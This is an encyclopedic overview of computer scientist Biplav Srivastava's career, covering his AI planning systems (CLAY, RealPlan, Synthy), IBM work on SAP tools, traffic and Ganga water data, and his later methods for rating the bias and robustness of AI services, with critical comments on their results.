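# Biplav Srivastava: from AI planning research to trusted AI

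## Who is Biplav Srivastava?

Biplav Srivastava is a professor of computer science at the University of South Carolina. He researches programs that plan actions and, since 2018, ways for an outside party to test whether an AI system deserves trust. He trained at Arizona State University and spent nearly two decades at IBM, in India and the United States, before moving to South Carolina in July 2020. The University of South Carolina's *2025 artificial intelligence faculty experts list* (2025) includes him under AI ethics, safety and governance, and says his research helps people make decisions in health care, education and elections. In the CV he wrote on joining the university, Srivastava described his aim more broadly as helping people decide rationally when data are poor, goals change and resources are short.

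### The ideas behind the work

In AI planning, researchers build programs that find a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Suppose someone is at home with a flat bicycle tyre and has a train to catch in an hour. The starting state is the flat tyre, the place and the time, and the goal is to be on the train. The available actions are pumping the tyre, cycling, walking and taking a taxi. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand (cycling needs an inflated tyre) and effects (after cycling, the person is at the station).

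An AI planner is a program that searches through combinations of actions until it finds one that reaches the goal. A travel app that combines a walk, a bus and a train into one trip does a narrow version of this. Scheduling is a separate problem that involves assigning resources and times to actions a person or program has already chosen, for example by deciding which taxi should come and when.

A service is a software component that other programs call over a network without seeing its code or data. For example, a phone's weather app usually fetches its forecast from a service that another organisation runs. A planner can treat a service as an action that needs an input and produces an output, and much of Srivastava's work at IBM developed from this idea.

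Black-box testing means judging a system only by its outputs for chosen inputs, so people can do it without access to the system's code or training data (the examples from which a machine-learning system learned). For example, a cook who puts a one-kilogram bag of sugar on a kitchen scale and reads 900 grams has found a fault without knowing how the scale works.

Srivastava uses the term "trusted AI" for work on explanation, fairness, data privacy, human-AI interaction and testing. All of these matter when a bank's chatbot turns down a loan. The applicant may want to know the reason, whether a man and a woman with the same income would get the same answer, who else will see the salary figures, and how to reach a human. The bank needs evidence that the chatbot works before customers use it.

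### Education and career

Srivastava earned a B.Tech. in computer science in 1993 from the Indian Institute of Technology at Banaras Hindu University (IIT-BHU), then worked for a year in New Delhi as an assistant system analyst at Tata Consultancy Services. He moved to Arizona State, where he finished a master's degree in 1996 and a doctorate in 2000. These dates come from his CV, and the University of South Carolina's faculty page *Biplav Srivastava* has the same years for the three degrees. Throughout his doctorate he also worked as an engineer in Phoenix at the chip maker VLSI Technology, which became part of Philips. His CV lists those four years as full-time software development.

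Srivastava's doctoral adviser was Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher who later served as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In his CV, Kambhampati (2024) lists Srivastava among the Ph.D. students he supervised, with the dissertation *Efficient Planning by Effective Resource Reasoning*, dated March 2000. The same entry includes Srivastava's 1996 master's thesis, on unifying the planning methods of the day and building planners from them. The two published journal articles together from 1998 to 2012.

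Srivastava worked briefly as core technology architect at Bodha.com, a start-up in Los Altos, California, before joining IBM Research in 2001. He worked in Delhi and Bangalore until 2007, at the T.J. Watson laboratory in New York until 2009, in New Delhi until 2016, and then at Watson again for two years. The best-known products of his planning research are RealPlan, a planner from his doctoral years, and Synthy, a system from his first period at IBM in India that assembles services automatically.

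In 2018 he moved from IBM's research division to its Chief Analytics Office as a Distinguished Data Scientist. His job was to get AI technologies adopted across a large global business and understand their effect on the workforce, according to *Biplav Srivastava*, a biography from that time on the website of ISSIP, a professional society for service innovation. One project, in the second half of 2019, was a randomised trial of that effect, which his CV describes as joint work with MIT.

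Srivastava leads the AI for Society research group at South Carolina. Its website, AI4Society, lists its research areas as trusted AI, applying data to social problems, and neuro-symbolic methods, which combine explicit rules and logic with neural networks that learn from examples.

### Business software, traffic and water

Much of Srivastava's work at IBM had little to do with planners. Some of it was for consultants who install SAP, packaged software that large companies use to run their accounts, orders and personnel. A company that has grown by buying others can end up with half a dozen SAP installations, each customised by people who have since left. *Improving SAP Projects with Model-Driven Technologies for Global Delivery* (Goodwin, Ivan and colleagues, 2009), an IBM report with Srivastava among its ten authors, describes three tools for merging them. The first compares a client's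 system with a fresh copy from the vendor to find the client's customisations. The second is a library of about 14,000 reusable designs and documents from earlier projects, which librarians vet and clear of client information. The third lets a consultant view two configurations side by side and reconcile them. The report describes two client projects, one of which had six months to merge two American systems into one, but gives no figures for time or money saved.

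A library like that needs clean text, and old project files are a poor source of it because teams alter the templates they start from. Srivastava and Chang (2010), in *Business Insight from Collection of Unstructured Formatted Documents with IBM Content Harvester*, compare the problem to making one shopping list from four recipes. The user gives their program "landmarks", the words just before (and, if needed, just after) the wanted passage. The program then strips away the formatting, extracts the passage, replaces client names and other sensitive terms, and labels the result so that people can search it.

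On 242 process documents from a pharmaceutical project, the program needed only 25 landmarks for 24 kinds of content and found 86 per cent of what the users wanted. It did badly on documents of 35 to 60 pages from a high-tech client, which varied so much that three kinds of content took 13 landmarks. The authors rated these sets as unsuitable. In a five-week pilot inside IBM, users spent most of their time writing the landmarks, and the tool beat manual work mainly on moderately similar documents of about ten pages.

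Srivastava and his colleagues won IBM's Corporate Award in 2012 for the SAP tools. He describes it as the company's highest internal award. In his CV, he says the tools had an impact of several billion dollars on IBM's consulting business. This figure and his other claims of commercial impact and of being first in a field are self-reported.

Cities in developing countries seldom have the road sensors that traffic systems in richer places rely on, so Srivastava built journey recommenders from public transport timetables and live data that already existed for other purposes. He worked on traffic with government agencies in Boston, Singapore, Vietnam and India, and by his account the recommenders prompted some cities to start pilot studies. His CV has no figures on whether travellers arrived sooner. A later project, from 2018, predicted Indian train delays with a zero-shot method, which makes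 predictions for cases missing from its training data.

Data on rivers were also scarce. More than 400 million people use water from the Ganga basin, but they had little information to help them decide whether to bathe in the river or irrigate a field from it. From 2015, Srivastava led BlueWater, an IBM platform that gathered pollution readings and made them available to other programs. In *An Open, Multi-Sensor, Dataset of Water Pollution of Ganga Basin*, Srivastava, Sandha and colleagues (2016) released readings from more than 60 locations: 117 data points from laboratory tests, 10,506 from portable sensors, and 78 from Neer Bandhu ("water friend"), a phone app that lets people photograph and describe a stretch of river.

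A second app, GangaWatch, showed the readings to the public. *The GangaWatch Mobile App to Enable Usage of Water Data* (Sandha, Srivastava and Randhawa, 2017) describes how the user picks a place on a map and a purpose, and the app highlights the relevant measurements and colours the unsafe ones red. Safe limits depend on the purpose. The standards in the dataset require at least 6 milligrams of dissolved oxygen per litre for drinking water but only 5 for bathing, so water with a reading of 5.5 meets the standard for bathing but not for drinking.

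The researchers also studied the Ardh Kumbh of 2016, a religious gathering that drew an estimated 100 million people to the river at Haridwar between January and April. They took readings on five days along 76 kilometres of the river and its canal. Overall water quality was worse around Har-ki-Pauri, the most sought-after bathing place, than upstream or downstream of it, while dissolved oxygen stayed within safe limits along the whole stretch. These results are of limited use to bathers because, as Srivastava and colleagues note, the sensors could not measure faecal contamination. The quality index was based on acidity, conductivity, oxygen and cloudiness. Five days is also a small sample of a festival that lasted for months. The sensors did provide more spatial detail than earlier studies of the Kumbh festivals, which had relied on laboratory samples from a few selected spots.

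### Honours, papers and patents

Three professional societies have given Srivastava a senior grade of membership. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him a Distinguished Scientist in 2014, which, according to his CV, recognises significant scientific achievement and impact. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) made him a Senior Member in 2018 for technical achievements, and AAAI did the same in 2020 for contributions and service to the AI community.

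Master Inventor is an honour IBM gives for patent activity. Srivastava received it for three terms of three years, beginning in 2011, 2014 and 2019, and left IBM before the last one ended.

Other prizes went to particular systems. An assistant for exploring data on planets outside the solar system won the best demonstration award at AAAI's 2018 conference, and Clarity, an IBM program that assesses how competitive a product is, won an award for deployed applications in 2020. Srivastava also received a best-paper prize at a workshop on AI safety in 2019 and a public-engagement fellowship from the American Association for the Advancement of Science in 2020. The South Carolina group won two more prizes at AAAI in 2024, according to AI4Society's *Awards* page. One was for a program that recommends teams of researchers to answer calls for proposals, and the other was for a planning-based simulation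 of how information spreads through social networks.

Sources give different counts of Srivastava's patents. His 2020 CV lists 55 US patents, the university's faculty page more than 50, and his undated personal web page more than 65. The most recent count is from an outside aggregator, Patent Leaderboard, whose *Biplav Srivastava* page lists 77, the newest from June 2025. It attributes 73 of them to IBM and two to the delivery company DoorDash, where he never worked according to his CV, so either those two patents changed hands or the site matched them wrongly.

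Srivastava's CV and faculty page both give his number of papers as more than 150, while his personal page gives more than 180. By 2025, the computer-science bibliography dblp listed 31 journal articles and 117 conference papers on its page *Biplav Srivastava*, a total of 148, which is close to the lower figure. The higher figure may well include workshop papers and other work that dblp files separately or leaves out.

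## What did Srivastava contribute to AI planning?

Srivastava's research on planning began with a trade-off between generality and speed. A general planner accepts problems from any domain, such as deliveries or car repair, if someone describes the available actions. A programmer can also write a planner for deliveries alone and build in what dispatchers know, for example that a plane shouldn't land where it has nothing to load or unload. The specialised planner is usually faster, but it can't plan car repairs.

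### CLAY: generating a planner for one domain

Srivastava and Kambhampati (1998), in *Synthesizing Customized Planners from Specifications*, tried to get both advantages by having a computer write most of the specialised planner. Their system, CLAY, combines a general theory of planning with knowledge about one domain. The theory defines what a plan is and how to extend an unfinished one. The domain knowledge consists of the available actions and rules for rejecting wasteful plans. KIDS (Kestrel Interactive Development System), a tool that derives programs from formal specifications, turns the theory and domain knowledge into a planner for any problem in that domain.

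Many of their tests used the blocks world, a standard test domain in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. One of their rules forbids moving the same block twice in a row. A stricter rule lets a block move only from its starting place to the table and from the table to its final place.

A conventional planner applies such rules by producing an unfinished plan and then checking it. KIDS builds the checks into the planner's code and removes repeated work. Suppose a plan must never return to an earlier state, and it has just reached its 30th state. The planner has already compared the first 29 states with each other, so it only has to compare the new state with those 29, instead of making all 435 comparisons among the 30. KIDS can find this shortcut only if the user has written down the law behind it. Srivastava and Kambhampati thought this incremental checking was the main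 reason for their planners' speed.

The rules made a large difference. With the rule against moving a block twice in a row, a generated planner turned a stack of 14 blocks upside down in under a minute and a stack of 22 in under half an hour. Without the rule, a generated planner couldn't do this with five blocks in the same time. In a delivery domain, a planner with rules solved a problem with 12 packages, 4 planes and 8 places in under a minute, while one without rules failed with only two planes. A third planner took less than a minute to find a 31-step plan for changing a flat tyre and putting the tools away.

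A general planner might have done just as well with the same rules, so Srivastava and Kambhampati also compared their generated planners with UCP, a general planner they had published in 1995. UCP can build a plan forwards from the start, backwards from the goal, or by inserting actions in the middle, which lets it imitate several older planners. On each of two sets of blocks problems, they gave the rule about moving blocks via the table to both the best version of UCP and the best generated planner. The generated planner did better on both sets.

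Without any rules, UCP beat a generated planner on one of the sets, so the advantage came from how the generated planners used the rules. UCP got slower on one set when it had the rule, which the authors suspected was because it called a separate function at every step to check the rule. They compared the planners in this detail only in the blocks world.

CLAY took a lot of work to use. Srivastava and Kambhampati described a steep learning curve, and they often had to rewrite their domain knowledge after KIDS failed to make use of it. The specification was typically longer than the planner that KIDS produced from it, so they advised against CLAY for anyone who needed one planner for one domain. They also reported that Graphplan, a general planner from 1995, could solve their test problems at least as fast. Graphplan needs no domain rules, so there was little practical reason to use CLAY on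 those problems.

### RealPlan: choosing actions first and resources later

General planners improved quickly in those years. Kambhampati says in *Integrating Planning and Scheduling*, a set of talk slides, that in four or five years they went from finding plans of five or six actions in minutes to finding plans of up to 100 actions. But extra resources could make them slower. If a robot has two hands instead of one, "lift block A" becomes two possible actions, and with 140 hands it becomes 140. The planner can waste a lot of time on plans that differ only in which hand does what.

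RealPlan, from Srivastava's doctoral research, avoids this by making the two decisions separately. On Arizona State University's *RealPlan Home Page*, Srivastava compares it to project management, in which someone lists tasks and then schedules them with a tool such as Microsoft Project. RealPlan first chooses actions as if resources were unlimited. A scheduler then assigns the resources by solving a constraint satisfaction problem, in which every variable must be given a value without breaking any rule. Here the variables are the actions, the values are the resources, and the rules stop two actions from using the same resource at the same time.

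Suppose blocks A and B sit on top of two separate stacks, the goal is to have both on the table, and the robot has a left and a right hand. The planner ignores the hands and produces a two-step plan to lift both blocks and then put both down. The scheduler then assigns a hand to each block. The robot lifts both blocks at the same time, so it needs a different hand for each, and the hand that lifts a block must also put it down. Using the left hand for A and the right for B meets both constraints.

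If a third block, C, is added on top of a third stack, the shortest plan with unlimited hands still has two steps. The robot lifts all three blocks, then puts them all down. The scheduler assigns the left hand to A and the right to B, and has no hand for C. Swapping the hands doesn't help. The robot needs a four-step plan in which it lifts A and B, puts them down, lifts C and then puts C down.

RealPlan has two versions, which differ in how they replace a plan that fails. In the one-way version, RealPlan-MS ("master-slave"), the planner gets no information about why the plan failed. It has to start again, and its next plan may also need three hands at once. In RealPlan-PP ("peer-to-peer"), the scheduler identifies the set of actions it couldn't assign, here the three simultaneous lifts. An interface translates this into the planner's terms, and the planner avoids any plan with the same conflict.

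This works best when the explanation leaves out everything irrelevant. In an example from Kambhampati's slides, three actions compete for two resources, while two other actions use a separate pool of three. The scheduler has already assigned a resource from the separate pool when it gets stuck, but its explanation includes only the three competing actions, so the planner doesn't change the others needlessly.

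In Kambhampati's figures for one problem with eight blocks and four hands, the failure-guided version took less than ten seconds and the one-way version took more than two and a half hours. The gap should be much smaller when there are plenty of hands, because the first plan then works and there is no scheduling failure to explain.

According to Srivastava, RealPlan's plans are still correct and no longer than those of an ordinary planner. The separation also helps if something breaks while the robot is working. If one hand fails and a spare is idle, RealPlan can reassign the remaining actions without replanning the whole job. NASA later sponsored work on a successor that was also to handle time and numerical limits.

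Kalofonos and Norman independently tested RealPlan, Graphplan and three other planners in *Dealing with Superfluous Numbers of Agents* (2008). Each planner had to rebuild a tower of six blocks in a different order, with between 1 and 140 robot arms. Graphplan scaled poorly as arms were added. RealPlan's separation of planning from scheduling was meant to prevent this, but Kalofonos and Norman point out that large numbers of arms also affect its scheduler, which has to search through them. RealPlan had therefore moved part of the problem to the scheduler.

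Kalofonos and Norman presented their own planner, built on RealPlan's way of representing actions without specific resources. Their main addition was a cap on the number of arms the planner considers. Three simultaneous lifts never need more than three arms, so the planner can leave the other 137 out of its search.

### Synthy: assembling services

At IBM, Srivastava applied the same separation to business software. Companies wanted to build new applications from existing services instead of writing each one from scratch. *Towards Planning in Mainstream Applications* (2018), by Srivastava, Riabov and Botea, describes how Synthy does this. A developer specifies the new service, and Synthy works out which existing services to combine and how to connect them.

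For example, a city might want a service that takes spoken complaints in Tamil and emails them in English to the right department. Synthy's first stage, the logical composer, uses a planner to choose the types of component the service needs, ignoring which companies provide them: speech recognition, translation, a program that picks the department, and email. The second stage, the physical composer, chooses a provider for each type based on requirements such as price and speed, and produces a workflow that a computer can run. If each of the four types has three providers, there are 81 combinations, but the planner only has to find one sequence of four types.

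Both stages can produce several alternatives. If the translation provider goes offline, the program running the workflow can switch to another version, and Synthy has to plan again only if every alternative fails. Srivastava and colleagues call this limited tolerance of failures unique to Synthy.

There is less evidence of how well Synthy worked than of how well RealPlan did. Synthy's developers compared the effort of composing services with it to the effort of doing so by hand or with other automatic methods, but only qualitatively, so they did not measure the time saved. They did run speed tests on its planner, Planner4J, which handled common cases easily.

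Somebody also had to describe each service by hand before Synthy could use it, and a mistake in a description could make a request impossible to fulfil. Synthy's developers therefore added a tool that lets the user ask for the partial plans closest to the goal when the planner finds no solution. In the city example, a user who sees that a plan stops just before the email might realize that the translator's description doesn't specify English as its output language.

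### Offering several different plans

Synthy kept alternative plans in case one failed. Alternatives are also useful when the planner does not know what the user wants. Srivastava worked on this with Kambhampati and others in three papers listed on his *Planning* page. The first, *Domain Independent Approaches for Finding Diverse Plans*, came out in 2007. The other two, from 2009 and 2012, also dealt with users whose preferences are only partly known. For instance, a traveller may care about both time and money without having said how much a saved hour is worth. A planner can then offer a fast, expensive trip and a slow, cheap one, and let the traveller decide.

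The planner needs some way to tell whether two plans are really different. A simple measure compares their actions:

distance = 1 − (number of actions the plans share ÷ number of distinct actions in the two plans together)

The distance is 0 if the plans contain the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The traveller with a flat bicycle tyre and a train to catch could pump the tyre, cycle to the station and board the train, or call a taxi, ride to the station and board the train. These two plans share one action out of five, so the distance is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A plan to pump the tyre, cycle to the station, lock the bicycle and board the train would share three actions out of four with the first plan. Its distance from the first plan would be only 0.25, so the taxi is the more useful alternative to offer.

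Counting actions can also mislead. Calling one taxi firm and calling another are different actions, but most travellers would regard the two trips as the same. The measure also ignores the order of the actions, which matters if someone has to take medicine before a meal.

### Why developers seldom use planners

By 2018, planners had become much faster, but ordinary software developers still used them far less than machine learning or business rules. Srivastava and colleagues looked for the reasons in three applications: a journey planner, a system that assembles machine-learning programs, and Synthy.

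They consider the domain description the most critical part. Developers still mostly write it by hand, and those without a background in planning can find it frustrating to debug and maintain. Licensing is another obstacle, because two of the most popular planners, FF and Fast Downward, come under the GPL, whose conditions may rule them out for commercial products. Few leading planners were available in Java or as cloud services, so large applications had to connect to them through extra software and couldn't use their intermediate results. Developers also lacked good tools for viewing plans and standard ways to measure whether a planner was worth adding.

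The developers of MARIO, the system for machine learning, had to do a lot of work to get around these obstacles. Data scientists usually try only a few of the many possible combinations of methods for preparing data and making predictions. MARIO generates the combinations automatically and runs them on several software platforms. Its developers built their own planner and tuned it over several years. They also created a special language and editor for describing the components, and added more than 200 component descriptions. Srivastava and colleagues report that MARIO performed much better than the manual approach and that the organisation adopted it widely, but they give no figures.

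The journey planner, Docit, ran in cities including Rome and Haifa. Most journey planners assume that a traveller will make each connection, or avoid connections that look risky. Docit can include alternatives in a plan, such as taking a fast bus if it is still there and otherwise walking to the tram. These plans make trips more robust, but the developers found them hard to explain to people who knew nothing about AI. Most travellers expect a single list of steps. The developers also had to put a lot of work into standard features, such as letting users set a maximum walking time or choose an arrival time.

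All three teams built their own planners, which most developers don't have the resources to do. Srivastava and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to offer other licences, planners that developers can extend, better tools for writing domain descriptions, and standard tests of a planner's value to an application. They drew these conclusions from three systems built largely by experts. A survey of developers who had considered and rejected planners might have found other reasons for not using them, such as not knowing of one that fitted their problem.

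### Language models and planning

Large language models may let people avoid writing a domain description by hand, because they can describe a problem in ordinary language instead. But a fluent list of steps may still not work. For example, a generated recipe might call for folding in the egg whites before the eggs have been separated, whereas a planner checks the conditions of every action.

Srivastava has worked on planning with Vishal Pallagani and other members of his group in South Carolina. AI4Society's *Research Publications* page lists a paper by Srivastava and Pallagani, *The Case for Developing a Foundation Model for Planning-like Tasks from Scratch*, at a 2024 workshop of ICAPS, the main planning conference. The paper proposed building a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses, specifically for planning and similar tasks. General-purpose language models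 have improved greatly since 2024, so the case for a separate model needs new comparisons with current ones.

Two of the group's preprints can be used for such comparisons. PLANTS (2024) is a dataset for testing how well programs summarise plans and similar texts. FABLE (2025) tests language models on data-flow analysis of written procedures, or tracing where the result of one step is used later. In a recipe, for example, a model might have to work out that "the mixture" in step seven is what the cook made in step two. The model has to infer this from the text because it lacks the description of each action's conditions and effects that a planner uses.

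At ICAPS in 2025, Pallagani, Srivastava and two colleagues presented a review of research on language models in planning. They used a partly automated method to sort the papers into categories and tracked how those categories changed as researchers' views shifted.

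## How did the work turn to trusted AI, and how do the ratings work?

Synthy chose services by requirements such as price and speed. But a service can also be biased, and developers usually can't examine the data that another company's service learned from. Srivastava and Francesca Rossi addressed this problem at IBM in *Towards Composable Bias Rating of AI Services* (2018). They give the example of a start-up that uses someone else's translator to build an app for posting messages in several languages. If the translator changes the gender of the people in a message, readers may think the user is prejudiced. Catalogues of services listed cost and function but not bias, so Srivastava and Rossi proposed an independent agency that would test services with its own data and publish a bias rating.

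Srivastava and Rossi cite a 2016 article on reusable services that Srivastava co-wrote. The citation and the similar subject matter suggest that his interest in trusted AI may have grown out of his work on assembling services. At IBM he also worked on a different trust problem, detecting tampered training data, which was the subject of his prize-winning 2019 workshop paper.

### A two-step test for bias

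The tester first decides what counts as unbiased. For gender, Srivastava and Rossi chose text in which half the pronouns are "he" and half are "she". In the first step of the test, the service receives unbiased text. If its output is biased, the service gets the worst rating, "biased", and the test ends.

If the output is unbiased, the tester moves on to text where most pronouns are one gender. A service whose output is also lopsided gets the rating "data-sensitive biased", because it passes on bias without adding any. A service that produces balanced output from lopsided input gets the best rating, "unbiased compensating".

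Srivastava and Rossi tested a translator by translating English text into another language and back, then counting the pronouns. One of their texts was "He is a Nurse. She is a Optician." Google Translate turned it into "That nurse. It's an Optic." after translating it into Turkish and back. Turkish has a single word for "he" and "she", so the Turkish text doesn't show the gender and the translator can't recover it when translating back into English.

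When translating through Hindi, both Google and Russia's Yandex changed the male nurse to a woman and the female optician to a man. The output still had one "he" and one "she", so a test that only counts pronouns misses the swap. This gap is serious because users would probably want a bias rating to show that a translator turns male nurses into women.

The full experiment used two translators and eight languages. For each combination, Srivastava and Rossi generated 20 texts with equal numbers of "he" and "she", 20 with 90 per cent "he" and 20 with 90 per cent "she". Translating all the texts there and back took 1,920 translations.

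| Language | Google | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | Biased | Data-sensitive |
| Italian | Biased | Data-sensitive |
| Hindi | Compensating | Biased |
| Arabic, French, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish | Data-sensitive | Data-sensitive |

A translator's overall rating is its worst rating for any language, so both Google and Yandex were rated biased. Without Turkish and Hindi, which don't distinguish "he" from "she", Yandex improved to data-sensitive, but Google stayed biased because of Italian. Italian has separate pronouns, but it also allows sentences without a subject, and Google lost the gender in some of them.

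Google's rating for Hindi shows a problem with the scale. Each set of 20 texts has 40 pronouns, and in the mostly male set 36 of them are "he". To get the best rating, a translator would have to return only about 20, which means wrongly changing the gender of about 16 people. The scale makes more sense for a service like image search, where users may want balanced results even if the underlying collection is unbalanced.

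The ratings for Arabic are also surprising, because both translators lost both pronouns in the nurse example. A possible reason is that the first step only checks whether the output resembles one of the two lopsided distributions. Text with no "he" or "she" resembles neither, so it passes.

Srivastava and Rossi called their ratings preliminary. They had tested two translators for one protected attribute, using one sentence pattern, and had ignored verbs, which also show gender in some languages. They thought a definitive rating would require testing every language a translator supports, using more varied text, and comparing the results in several ways.

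### Combining the ratings of two services

Many applications are composite systems. For instance, one service might write a caption for a photograph and a second might judge whether the caption is positive or negative. Srivastava and Rossi wanted to work out the rating of such a system from the ratings of its parts, without testing every combination:

| First service | Second service is biased | Second service is data-sensitive | Second service is compensating |
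|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Unknown | Biased | Compensating |
| Data-sensitive | Biased | Data-sensitive | Compensating |
| Compensating | Biased | Data-sensitive | Compensating |

If the second service is compensating, the whole system is too, so nobody needs to rate the first. The rule fails when both services are biased. Their biases may cancel out or add up, so the tester has to treat the system as a new service and test it from scratch.

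The table's entry for a compensating service followed by a data-sensitive one also looks wrong. It lists the combined system as data-sensitive. But a compensating service always produces unbiased output, and a data-sensitive service leaves unbiased input unbiased, so the combined system should count as compensating. The same entry appears in a later review, *Advances in Automatically Rating the Trustworthiness of Text Processing Services* (Srivastava, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2023).

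### Trust ratings for chatbots

In that review, Srivastava and colleagues compare ratings to the nutrition labels on packaged food. Food manufacturers label their own products, but an independent party would rate the AI services.

The review also describes a trust rating for chatbots that Srivastava, Rossi and two colleagues developed in 2020. The rating can cover bias, abusive language, leaks of private information and the complexity of the conversation. Users can weight these differently, so someone asking about an illness might care most about leaks. The rating also shows what could make the chatbot less trustworthy: a different model, different training data, its conversations with users, or a combination of these.

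Srivastava and colleagues report that a user study showed the translator ratings to be useful. But they acknowledge that the labels for translators and chatbots don't generalise to other kinds of AI, and they proposed a method based on cause and effect instead.

### Measuring cause and effect

Srivastava developed the causal method at South Carolina with Kausik Lakkaraju, a doctoral student, and Marco Valtorta, a computer scientist at the university. In *Rating Sentiment Analysis Systems for Bias through a Causal Lens* (Lakkaraju, Srivastava and Valtorta, 2023), they applied the method to sentiment analysers, programs that score how positive or negative a text is. In the sentence "Amanda is feeling angry", the word "angry" should affect the score, but Amanda's gender and race should not.

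The average treatment effect (ATE) measures how strongly the output responds to something that should matter:

ATE = E[O | do(T=1)] − E[O | do(T=0)]

Here O is the output, E is the average, and T is the treatment, for instance whether the emotion word is positive (1) or negative (0). "Do" means the tester sets the word instead of using the sentences as found.

Suppose an analyser gives sentences with "happy" a score of 0.6 if they are about men and 0.8 if they are about women. With "grim", the scores are −0.6 and −0.4. Changing "grim" to "happy" raises the score by 1.2 for either gender, so the treatment effect is 1.2.

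Now suppose the test data has 50 sentences about men, of which 45 are happy, and 50 about women, of which 45 are grim. The average score is 0.62 for the happy sentences and −0.42 for the grim ones, a difference of only 1.04. Gender is a confounder here, meaning it affects both the emotion word and the score. The tester corrects for this by giving men and women the same weight in both averages, which brings the difference back to 1.2. The confounding measure, deconfounding impact estimation (DIE), is the gap between the corrected and uncorrected differences, or 0.16.

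The weighted rejection score (WRS) measures whether the output differs between groups, such as men and women. The tester runs a t-test, a standard check of whether a difference is larger than chance would explain, at three confidence levels. A difference adds 1.0 to the score if it is significant at 95 per cent confidence, 0.8 at 70 per cent and 0.6 at 60 per cent.

Lakkaraju, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Human v/s Synthetic Test Data and Round-tripping on Assessment*, used this score on conversations between 18 people and ALLURE, a chatbot that teaches them to solve a Rubik's Cube. They put "Hey boy" or "Hey girl" in front of each message to match the user's gender. With one analyser, a small GRU neural network, the difference between men and women was significant at all three levels, giving a score of 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, the highest possible for one comparison. With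 an analyser based on the language model DistilBERT, the difference was significant only at the 60 per cent level, giving a score of 0.6. TextBlob, which looks words up in a list, scored 0.

To turn these scores into ratings, the tester sorts the analysers by score and divides them into levels, here from 1 (least biased) to 3. An analyser's rating therefore depends partly on which others it is compared with.

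A program that ignored gender and gave random scores also got 2.4 on the ALLURE messages. Such a program has about a 40 per cent chance of failing the test at 60 per cent confidence, and about a 5 per cent chance of failing at all three levels. One high score is therefore weak evidence of bias, and testers would need several datasets to rule out chance.

### Real conversations and artificial sentences

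Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested whether artificial sentences give a realistic picture. On sentences generated from templates, such as "I made this boy feel grim", the three ordinary analysers scored 0, 0 and 0.6 for gender. On messages that 31 graduate students had sent to Unibot, a university helpdesk chatbot, the same analysers scored between 4.6 and 5.9. Three people judged the sentiment of the messages, and their judgements scored 0.

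An agency that tests only with artificial sentences could therefore miss bias that appears in real use. But the researchers didn't know the students' gender, so they added "Hey boy" to some conversations and "Hey girl" to others. The analysers may have responded to differences in what the students wrote. The human judges' score of 0 makes this less likely, but the judges could only choose between negative, neutral and positive, so they might have missed small differences.

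The study's confounding figures are harder to accept. For one set of template sentences, the human judges gave every negative sentence −1. The average of those scores should be −1 however the tester weights men and women, but the paper has a corrected average of −0.17 and a confounding measure of 83 per cent.

Expressing the measure as a percentage also makes small changes look very large when the original average is close to zero. In one test of the GRU analyser, a change from −0.02 to 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1, counted as 400 per cent.

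### Rating forecasts of share prices

Lakkaraju, Kaur and colleagues (2025) applied the method beyond text, to models that predict share prices, in *Creating a Causally Grounded Rating Method for Assessing the Robustness of AI*. They gave each model 80 days of prices for one of six companies, including Meta, Pfizer and Citigroup, and asked it to predict the next 20. Then they damaged the input to see how much worse the predictions became. They zeroed, halved or deleted some prices, and for models that also read charts or other images, they changed a single pixel or the colours.

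A small treatment effect is better here, because a robust model should cope with damaged data. Zeros did the most harm, with an average effect of 20.25 on a model's largest error. Across all the kinds of damage, ARIMA, a traditional statistical method, had the highest average effect at 27.73. Google's Gemini had the lowest, 5.89, when it received a chart as well as the numbers. Neither result is a good guide to accuracy on its own. Chronos, a model built for forecasting, had the smallest percentage errors, and ARIMA was best at predicting whether a price would rise or fall.

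The researchers treated company and industry as protected attributes, and found larger differences in error between industries than between companies in the same industry. But they measured errors in dollars, so differences in share price may explain part of this. A 2 per cent error is $10 on a $500 share and $1 on a $50 share.

In a user study that showed people the models' prediction errors together with the ratings, the ratings made it easier to compare how robust the models were.

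### Using a planner to choose the models

The 2018 rule for combining ratings assumes that a service behaves the same way in a composite system as it did when tested alone. But the second service receives the first one's output, which may be very different from the test data. *Rating Composite AI Models for Robustness Through Probabilistic Planning* (ICAPS 2026), by Lakkaraju, Patra and colleagues, cites research by Dwork and Ilvento on how fair models can form an unfair system, and work by Mangal and colleagues, who found that chaining robust classifiers can make the result less reliable. By this account, even two services that add no bias of their own may need to be tested together.

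The group's earlier results with translators are consistent with this. When Lakkaraju and colleagues translated Unibot's replies into Danish and back before analysing them, the GRU analyser's bias score fell from 5.9 to 1.9. On the template sentences, the same procedure raised it from 0.6 to 1.8. The effect of adding a translator depended on the text, so no one could have predicted both results from a fixed label for each part.

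For the 2026 paper, the researchers returned to AI planning. Their planner builds a composite system one stage at a time, and choosing a model for a stage counts as an action. It tries many combinations on random batches of data and learns which choices bring the highest reward:

R = η₁ATE − η₂WRS − η₃DIE − η₄Cost

The weights η₁ to η₄ reflect how much the user cares about each part. A high reward means the models respond to what should matter, treat groups alike, show little confounding and cost little to run.

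In the first task, the planner could translate Unibot messages into Spanish or Danish and back, or leave them unchanged, and then had to pick a sentiment analyser. Only the bias score and the cost counted, with equal weight. A translation cost 0.5, so it was worth using only if it cut the bias score by more than 0.5. The second task offered the same choices for the ALLURE conversations, where gender could also act as a confounder. The other two tasks used artificial data and much longer chains.

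Lakkaraju and colleagues compared the planner with random choices and a simple heuristic. At each stage, the heuristic tries every model on the current batch and picks the one with the lowest sum of bias score and cost, without considering later stages. The table shows the total reward for the best version of the planner in each task, and values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Planner | Heuristic | Random choice |
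|---|---|---|---|
| Unibot messages | −0.36 | −0.25 | −2.30 |
| ALLURE conversations | −0.50 | −2.24 | −3.50 |
| Artificial data, 10 stages | −10.93 | −10.45 | −14.09 |
| Artificial data, 30 stages | −11.06 | −10.14 | −13.85 |

The planner easily beat random choice, but the heuristic did better in three of the four tasks. In the 10-stage task, always using the same low-bias model scored −11.04, better than one version of the planner at −11.14. The planner's clearest success was on the ALLURE conversations. Even there, it skipped the translation and used TextBlob in 93 per cent of runs, so it had mostly found a good single model.

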